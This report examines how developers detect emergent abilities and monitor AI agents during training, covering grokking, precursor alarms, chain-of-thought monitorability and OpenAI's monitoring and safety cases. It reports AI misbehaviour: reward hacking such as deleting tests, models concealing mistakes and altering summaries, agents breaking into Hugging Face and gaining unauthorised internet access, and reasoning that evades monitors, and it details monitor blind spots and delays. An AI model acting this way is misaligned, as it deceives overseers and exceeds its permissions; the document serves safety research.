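P(U) is the power set of U, which contains every possible combination of its members. If U contains only virus writing and password cracking, P(U) has four members: neither, either one alone, or both. (Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, the preprint of the paper, wrote i ∈ I for a single input. The journal prints i ⊆ I, probably by mistake.)

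Yampolskiy takes P(U) as a sign of how hard monitoring is, but testers can ask about each capability separately. Twenty capabilities have more than a million combinations but take only 20 questions. The harder tasks are making accurate predictions for every input and knowing what belongs in U before the model can do any of it. The formula also omits the requirement, included in the definition in words, that people identify a capability early enough to intervene.

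In places he argues that advanced systems can't be highly monitorable, but in the abstract he claims only that people can't reliably foresee some capabilities. This weaker claim is probably true, and a developer can accept it and still watch for particular dangerous capabilities.

### Whether emergent abilities are undetectable by definition

Yampolskiy's central argument is that "by definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected", because they arise from complex interactions that nobody explicitly designed into the system. But people can often foresee things that nobody designed. Commuters, for example, know which road will be jammed at eight in the morning, even though no driver plans the jam.

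We could instead define an emergent ability as one that nobody could have detected beforehand. Yampolskiy's statement would then be true, but we could no longer use it to show that a particular ability, such as writing viruses, is emergent, because only evidence about training can show that.

His better point is that early signs of an ability in smaller models don't help if nobody thinks to look for that ability. He was replying to Schaeffer and colleagues, who traced many sudden jumps in ability to the way tests were scored. To catch more of these untested abilities, he suggests tools that search across many prompts for new capabilities instead of repeating a fixed set of tests.

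### Speed, observation and hidden backdoors

Several of Yampolskiy's other arguments concern AI systems already in use. For example, these systems react much faster than people, so a human supervisor may be too late to stop a trading program from crashing a market. Speed matters less during training, because large training runs take weeks or months and developers can pause them. His concern that thorough testing may take longer than the training itself is more relevant here.

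AI monitors can read far more output than people and react much faster, which answers the argument that people are too slow, but Yampolskiy says that his conclusion applies to AI monitors too. A faster monitor can predict from a checkpoint whether an ability will appear later only if the checkpoint contains some sign of it. Using AI monitors doesn't settle whether such signs exist, but if they do, an AI monitor may find them where people would have run out of time.

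Developers can save a checkpoint during a training run and test the copy while the run continues. Yampolskiy is therefore wrong about training runs when he compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and says that people must stop a system from learning to assess its state.

A model that recognises tests can behave differently during them. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. Saved checkpoints help because a system can't hide its reasoning before it has decided to do so. Researchers with better tools could later search old checkpoints for the first signs of that decision.

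His appeal to computational irreducibility has the same gap here as in his argument about prediction, because he doesn't show that training runs have no shortcuts. He adds that nobody can directly observe what a conscious AI system would experience. That matters for the system's welfare, but testers don't need to know whether a model feels anything to find out whether it can write a virus.

The most rigorous result he cites is about backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a classifier can build in a secret key for slightly changing any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. In the strongest version, no efficient procedure can tell this classifier from an ordinary one, even with full access to its code. This limit is of the intractable kind, and it matters to anyone who uses a model from a source they don't trust. But the result assumes a malicious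 trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces abilities that developers can't detect.

### What developers can see

During a run, developers can take several kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Overall progress, and sometimes a bump when an important ability forms | Most individual abilities |
| Size of the gradient (how strongly the error responds to small changes in the weights) | Unstable training or unusual data | What the model is learning |
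| Test scores of checkpoints | The abilities that the tests cover | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Internal activity and weights | A mechanism that forms before the ability it supports | Mechanisms that nobody knows how to recognise |

A model's average error can fall smoothly even if the model learns each ability suddenly, because it learns different abilities at different times. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. In the text "A B C A B", a previous-token head stores at C the information that the token before it was B. At the second B, an induction head uses that information to attend to C, the token that followed the first B, and makes C the likely next token.

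In one set of models, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The average error showed only a small bump, but a more specific score, the error on the 500th token of a text minus the error on the 50th, changed abruptly. A lower score means that the earlier text improves the model's predictions more. For example, errors of 2.6 on the 500th token and 3.0 on the 50th give a score of −0.4.

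Someone has to choose such a score in advance. Barez and colleagues describe a method that instead groups training examples whose errors decrease at the same time, and it has found abrupt learning that no predefined score showed. Internal measurements also become less reliable as the network reorganises itself during training. A probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at others, and different components can take over a task while the model's performance stays the same.

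### How a test can miss an ability

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at a certain kind of cyberattack in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails all 50 items in a test is 0.98^50, or 36%. Longer tests are less likely to miss the ability:

| Number of items | Chance of no success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 230 | 1% |

Testing several checkpoints helps detect a new ability if it grows gradually. If the success rate is 2% at one checkpoint and 4% at the next, and each is tested on a separate set of 50 items, the chance of seeing no successes at either is about 5%. But if the rate jumps from zero to 80% between checkpoints, success rates measured before the jump give no warning.

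Multiple-choice tests are worse at detecting rare abilities because models can guess. A model that knows the answers to 2% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 26.5% on average, compared with 25% for pure guessing. Testers would need about 5,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if they accepted a 5% false-alarm rate.

A checkpoint may also fail a test because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Testers can fine-tune a copy on the task, which often brings out an ability earlier than it would otherwise appear. Barez and colleagues report that researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Using only small models, the researchers could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have an ability. This method requires someone to choose the ability and collect examples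 of it beforehand.

### Grokking

Yampolskiy mentions "grokking" as a name for abilities that appear abruptly. Grokking has also become one of the clearest cases in which researchers can measure progress before an ability appears.

The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with the numbers from 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 equals 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

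The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones, so it had apparently memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums). Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds *a* and *b*:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *a* × *k* × 360°/113.
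2. It combines the two angles to get the angle for *a* + *b*. A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, which is 1 if *c* is right.
4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and prefers the answer with the highest total.

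If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is one too high scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised its error considerably, while removing everything else lowered it.

They then went back through the run and tracked two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed from its output, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

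| Epochs | Phase | Error on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was therefore building its general method for thousands of epochs before it did well on new sums. Training also used weight decay, a technique that keeps shrinking the network's weights. The general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favoured the method and eventually removed the memorised answers, which caused the sudden improvement.

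A year earlier, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) reported a similar result on a different puzzle. A network receives a row of bits and must output whether the number of 1s in a few particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. With three relevant positions among 30, there are 4,060 possible sets of positions. The networks' performance stayed flat and then improved abruptly. The paper showed mathematically that training had been strengthening the right solution all along, rather than guessing at random until it found it, although neither the average error nor the number of mistakes revealed this.

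These results refute the claim that abilities which appear suddenly are undetectable by definition. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't have used their measures to give a warning, because they built the measures from the five frequencies that the finished network used. At epoch 5,000, they would have had to pick those five out of 56, which allows about 3.8 million combinations. They also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, which didn't require knowing which ones. But this concentration rose sharply only during clean-up, when the error on new sums was already dropping. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

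Language models also train on far more data and usually see each text only a few times. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to large-scale pre-training.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights must be set for its error to stay low. Researchers can estimate it without knowing what mechanism the network is forming. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

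Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its error is lowest when *w* is 0. The coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as we tolerate less extra error. If the tolerated extra error is ε, the width of the range is proportional to ε^λ:

| Extra error | Width of range for ε = 0.01 | Width of range for ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
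| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| None, whatever *w* is | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

A model with *d* weights that all behave like the one in the first row has a coefficient of *d*/2. In a real network, many changes to the weights make little or no difference, so the coefficient is lower. The coefficient measures how complex the network's current solution is, and it can change a lot during training while the number of weights stays the same. To estimate it, a program makes many small changes to a checkpoint's weights, favouring those that keep the error low, and records how much the error rises on average.

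The theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. When a statistician weighs up possible solutions by Bayesian methods after *n* examples, the preferred one has, approximately, the lowest value of

*n* × error + λ × log *n*

Suppose that a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The complex solution's first term is lower by 0.01*n*, but its second term is higher by 20 × log *n*. With 1,000 examples, these differences are 10 and 138, so the simple solution is preferred. The two are about equal at 20,000 examples, and beyond that the complex one is preferred. A small increase in data can therefore cause a large change in the preferred solution. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this is only an analogy.

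In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million weights and in a model with about 50,000 weights that learned to fit lines to data. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, which divided the language model's training into five stages. The language model learned which token tends to follow another in the first stage and common phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third and induction heads in the fourth. Repeated runs gave similar divisions.

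The match between stages and mechanisms is good evidence that the coefficient detects real changes. But Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the completed curve before they looked for stage boundaries, which a developer can't do in the middle of a run. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the coefficient also tracks when networks begin to generalise in grokking. Barez and colleagues say, however, that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a change before it happens.

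A change in the coefficient also doesn't show what the model has learned. In work that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers calculated it for individual attention heads and found a circuit for common sequences of tokens that needn't be adjacent. They found it without deciding beforehand what kind of head to look for, which is encouraging for detecting unknown abilities. But the calculation takes a lot of computing power, and researchers have tried the version for individual heads only on toy models.

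### Warnings before the ability appears

A warning system should be judged on training runs whose results nobody yet knows, and it must give no warning when the capability never develops. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by Gunner Levi Howe (2026), applied both standards to induction heads in small language models.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. An alarm went off when the previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one, reached a certain strength. This typically happened 975 steps before the ability appeared. After Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 runs, a 300-step range contained the actual time the ability appeared in all 15 other runs. A rule based on the average error was equally good at ranking the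 runs by when the ability appeared, but it typically gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way.

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that couldn't learn the ability, because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful for a different reason. With this language, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn to continue sequences. These false alarms stopped when the rule also required the model to be improving at predicting repeated text.

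The original rule then worked on new models with settings it hadn't seen. It placed the ability within the forecast range in 10 runs out of 10 for a wider network and 9 out of 10 for a different language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, more than doubled the delay between alarm and ability. Howe found that a proportional rule fitted better:

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

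An alarm at step 5,000 means the ability should appear at about step 5,950, with a forecast range of 5,550 to 6,800. In a further test with a new learning rate, the ability appeared within the forecast range for all five models.

These are real forecasts, but they cover only one ability, whose precursor was already known. The final version of the alarm did not go off in any of the 33 models that couldn't learn the ability, but an alarm with a 9% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in 20. In public checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo, another series of open language models, the previous-token head also formed before the ability. One OLMo model had the head but not yet the ability after a billion tokens of training. None of the models Howe tested had more than about a billion weights.

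Howe acknowledges that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have only one training run, with no run lacking the capability to compare it to. Such comparison runs may be feasible for medium-sized models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They did this to prevent the models from acquiring the knowledge, but the models could also serve as comparison runs, since an alarm for that knowledge should not go off on them.

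Chance limits how well earlier training runs can predict a new one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The runs that learned it did so at widely varying times, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Barez and colleagues cite another study of repeated runs, which found that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training, although some runs differ substantially.

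Baherwani and colleagues also took the checkpoint just before an ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its attention heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the ability. Apparently only the right attention patterns were missing, and the rest of the network was almost ready. A developer couldn't use this experiment as a warning, because it requires patterns from a checkpoint that already has the ability.

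The model's average error may provide a rougher warning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that researchers will find error thresholds at which abilities such as advanced reasoning tend to emerge. Developers could then prepare tests as a training run approached a threshold, but only for abilities that earlier models have had.

Developers can also look for unwanted traits during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. Developers can also check the training data beforehand and flag examples that would push the model in one of these directions. This warns them before training starts, but only about traits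 that somebody has already named.

### How often to test

Some safety rules tie testing to the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts improvements in training methods), even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to run lighter tests at trigger points during development. Developers choose these points and can define them by time, computing power or stage of development, among other things.

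A fourfold interval between tests leaves long gaps. If the last test comes at the end of a run, the previous two come when the run is 25% and about 6% complete, so the final gap covers three quarters of the training. Induction heads formed while the amount of training only doubled, so that change could easily fall between two tests. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, abilities jumped between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run.

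The right interval between tests depends on how much warning a precursor gives. Under Howe's rule, the ability appears when training has gone on 1.19 times as long as it had at the alarm. With tests at every fourfold increase in training length, there is only about one chance in eight that a test falls between the alarm and the ability's appearance, so the first test to find the precursor would usually find the ability too. Frequent automatic measurements, with longer tests whenever a measurement changes, would catch more of these cases at a reasonable cost.

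Barez and colleagues recommend that developers set an acceptable range for each measurement before the run. If a measurement leaves that range, developers should intervene, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data, and then keep testing because the unwanted ability may come back. Researchers have tried these steps separately, but no published system carries out the whole procedure on a large model.

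Discovering a new capability late does less harm if the model can't affect anything outside the training run, since developers can still decide not to release it. Withholding release offers less protection if the model uses tools during training, because it might use a new capability before anyone has tested for it.

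## Watching what AI agents do and reason during training

A model that uses tools during training can run programs, change files and send requests to other computers. Testing a checkpoint every few days doesn't show what the model did in between, so developers also have to monitor it during training. They can look at its actions, the reasoning it writes down and the activity inside the network.

### Why reinforcement learning makes monitoring harder

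A network only predicts existing text during pre-training, but in reinforcement learning on agentic tasks it acts while it learns, so a harmful action can do damage before anyone has scored the attempt.

The records are also too long for people to read. Suppose one round of training consists of 1,000 attempts, each producing 100,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. A person would need about five hours to read one attempt and 5,000 hours to read them all. Developers therefore use other models to do most of the reading.

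The scoring may also favour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as deleting the tests a program is supposed to pass. Suppose that an AI's honest attempts at a task succeed 10% of the time, but that it cheats in one attempt in 1,000 and always succeeds when it does. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the odds of cheating rise tenfold every round. Cheating then makes up 1% of attempts after one round, 9% after two and half after three. Real training methods are more complicated, but the example shows how behaviour too rare to notice can quickly become common.

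Reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks had led a model to other kinds of misconduct, similar to the emergent misalignment of models trained on insecure code. A developer who finds cheating on one set of tasks therefore has a reason to check the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### What actions show

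Actions are the most direct evidence, because a model has to act to delete a file or contact another computer. A monitor can compare each command with what the task allows. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks flags for misconduct from one reinforcement learning step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

The same action can have different explanations. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or hiding a mistake. A model that fails a test on purpose may take the same actions as one that can't do the task.

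A monitor that looks at one action at a time can miss a pattern that is visible only over a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that earlier tests had missed in a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI noticed them during limited internal use, paused access to the model and added a monitor for whole sessions. When it replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The replay shows an improvement on known failures, but can't show how many unknown ones the monitor would catch.

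Researchers measure a monitor's reliability by its recall, the share of bad cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it lets through. OpenAI's g-mean² score multiplies the two. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's list of research posts, includes work on further measures to use alongside this score.

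Even a monitor with a high score can produce mostly false alarms. A monitor with 90% recall and 99% specificity has a g-mean² of 0.89. If 100 records in a million contain misconduct, it flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 harmless records. Fewer than one alert in 100 is then real, and a person or another system still has to check the alerts.

### What written reasoning shows

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers, and reasoning monitorability is how much that text reveals. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers defined monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition, under which the evidence can also come from the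 actions themselves or from the model's internal activity.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading models' reasoning. The position paper has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They point out that models that exploit flaws in their scoring often write that they are doing so, for example with the phrase "Let's hack". They argue that reasoning can be informative because models can't succeed at some tasks without writing it down, and tend to write it down on others even when they don't need to.

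The argument from necessity depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn during pre-training to use words as people do. But they acknowledge that a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some serious harms may not require much reasoning. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

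OpenAI's 2026 reports of model misconduct show how useful written records can be. During its development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes from users, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* adds that OpenAI found 27 cases in which another model altered the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI warned that these reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

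Researchers can measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored in several ways. One is to set up tasks where they know whether the model misbehaved, then calculate what share of the misbehavior a monitor catches from the reasoning alone. Another is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier method, in which a language model rates the reasoning text for legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easy the text is to follow, and coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A legible text can still have poor coverage if the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down.

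Developers can sometimes get better evidence of a model's reasoning by using more computing power. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

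It may seem sensible to deduct points whenever a model writes that it plans to cheat. Suppose that a model can't solve a task honestly, and that the scoring works like this:

| What the model does | Task score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down its plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down its plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training would therefore favour cheating without a written plan. The developers would lose the evidence and keep the problem.

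OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule can be hard to follow. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, suggests that Claude models' greater control over their reasoning may have come from Anthropic accidentally training on it.

Korbak and colleagues explain that training the final answer to look good may also change the reasoning, even if no grader sees it, because the same weights produce both. If developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in the scoring, the ways of cheating that remain in later training runs may be the ones the monitor misses.

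The rule against grading a model's reasoning may also have a drawback. Korbak and colleagues say that directly shaping the reasoning might make some models safer, and that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning for carrying information about the model's output, without judging whether the reasoning looks safe. For example, suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it. Reasoning that makes the answer certain carries one bit of information. The method needs no monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to avoid what a monitor looks for. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other kinds of training. The test models were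 deliberately altered for the experiment, so it isn't yet clear how well the method would work in the largest training runs.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, the evidence on written reasoning was fairly reassuring. Researchers had begun to measure controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning when told to, such as by solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model with little control over its reasoning is probably less able to disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

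The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, were very different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from a test with more than 13,000 tasks, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of reasoning the model controlled as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

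These figures aren't directly comparable with the March figure, because models are less able to control longer reasoning. But the increase within the table is very large.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated on the day of Astra's release that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the evidence that Astra could escape notice came from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion because a model can use written reasoning to work through harmless-looking steps of a harmful task without stating their purpose.

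Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 cases, a recall of 90%. If Astra received 45 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times with the same recall, or 90 times with a recall of only 50%. OpenAI's monitors see actions as well as reasoning, which makes such a large fall in recall less likely, but the number of flags alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

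Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability. Others point to Astra's looped transformer, a design that runs some of its layers more than once and so allows more steps of reasoning between written tokens. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability alone doesn't explain the size of the decline, although it accepts that Astra uses only a little looping. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

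In November, Pachocki and colleagues published a study of what affects monitorability during a model's development. They found that some architecture changes and lower pre-training error both help models reason without writing their reasoning down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. But in the March study, reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, so the effect probably depends on training details that researchers don't yet understand.

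Pachocki and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. But a model's abilities to reason silently and to control its written reasoning are only proxies for its ability to escape a monitor. Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping a monitor.

### What internal activity shows

A model's internal activity may reveal something the model doesn't write. A probe is quick to run and can check this activity at every token for signs of deception or other misconduct. Testers can measure a probe's recall and specificity on labelled cases, as they do for other monitors.

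Persona vectors apply the same idea to a model's character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can get one from a plain-language description of a trait. They average the model's activity over replies that show the trait and over replies that don't, then subtract the second average from the first.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only three numbers. Its average activity is (4, 1, 2) in flattering replies and (1, 1, 3) in other replies, so the persona vector for flattery is (3, 0, −1). To score a checkpoint, developers multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

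| Checkpoint | Average activity on ordinary prompts | Score for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (2, 1, 2) | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Later | (3, 1, 2) | 9 + 0 − 2 = 7 |

The higher score suggests that training is making the model more flattering, and developers can then check whether its replies have changed. They can score the replies in a training set the same way. To test whether the vector affects flattery, they can subtract some of it from the model's activity and see whether the replies become less flattering.

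A probe may miss misconduct unlike the examples it was trained on, so OpenAI passes a random 5% of the activity that its probes didn't flag to a second monitor. If the probes miss 100 cases of some misconduct, there is a 99% chance that this sample includes at least one of them. If they miss only ten, the chance is 40%. The second monitor must still detect the misconduct in any case it receives.

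### How quickly OpenAI noticed problems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's misconduct monitors weren't active in that test. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

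The response was much faster in September, when a model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a monitor flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

| Incident | Who or what noticed it | Time until OpenAI knew | What OpenAI paused |
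|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack first | About nine days from the start of the attack | Model use in research clusters that involved running code or tools with internet access |
| September | OpenAI's automatic monitor | 15 minutes | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models |

After July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links these pauses to the incident and to early evidence of Astra's skill at cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

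OpenAI later replayed the July activity with its new monitors switched on, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This suggests that better coverage could have prevented much of the harm. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what had happened, and nobody has published an independent check. The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to detect something new, but it is a single case and provides no information about incidents the monitors missed. After reviewing past activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the July break-in wasn't an isolated event.

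The new system works in stages, starting with checks that need little compute and using more demanding ones for suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the largest reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to a model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. The model does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. If a turn lasts two hours, an action near its start could go unreviewed for almost that long. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

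People then need time to respond. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent might continue for an hour after a monitor first finds something suspicious. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

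### Safety cases for training

Monitors can produce alerts indefinitely without anyone deciding how much risk is acceptable, but a safety case requires that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. The practice of writing safety cases comes from industries where failures can kill people.

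On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write such an argument for reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models. The argument would cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines include checking training tasks for loopholes, keeping records that nobody can alter and tracking whether models recognise tests. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the affected training would stop automatically.

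With an automatic stop, a slow response would delay the training instead of giving the agent more time. But false alarms would also halt training, which could tempt a company to make its monitors less sensitive. The proposal's reviewers all work for the developer, so they may face pressure to let a run continue. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

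*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers who base a safety case on a model's written reasoning must show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. They must also keep the reasoning readable or find a reliable way to translate it. The decline in Astra makes both conditions harder to meet, and a safety case written for one model may not hold for the next.

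By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, and believes the most advanced models should train without live internet access. Its board's safety committee may oversee the decisions. OpenAI also plans to use adversarial audits as a main source of evidence, with other AI agents searching for situations where a model misbehaves.

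On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before a model passes each limit. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

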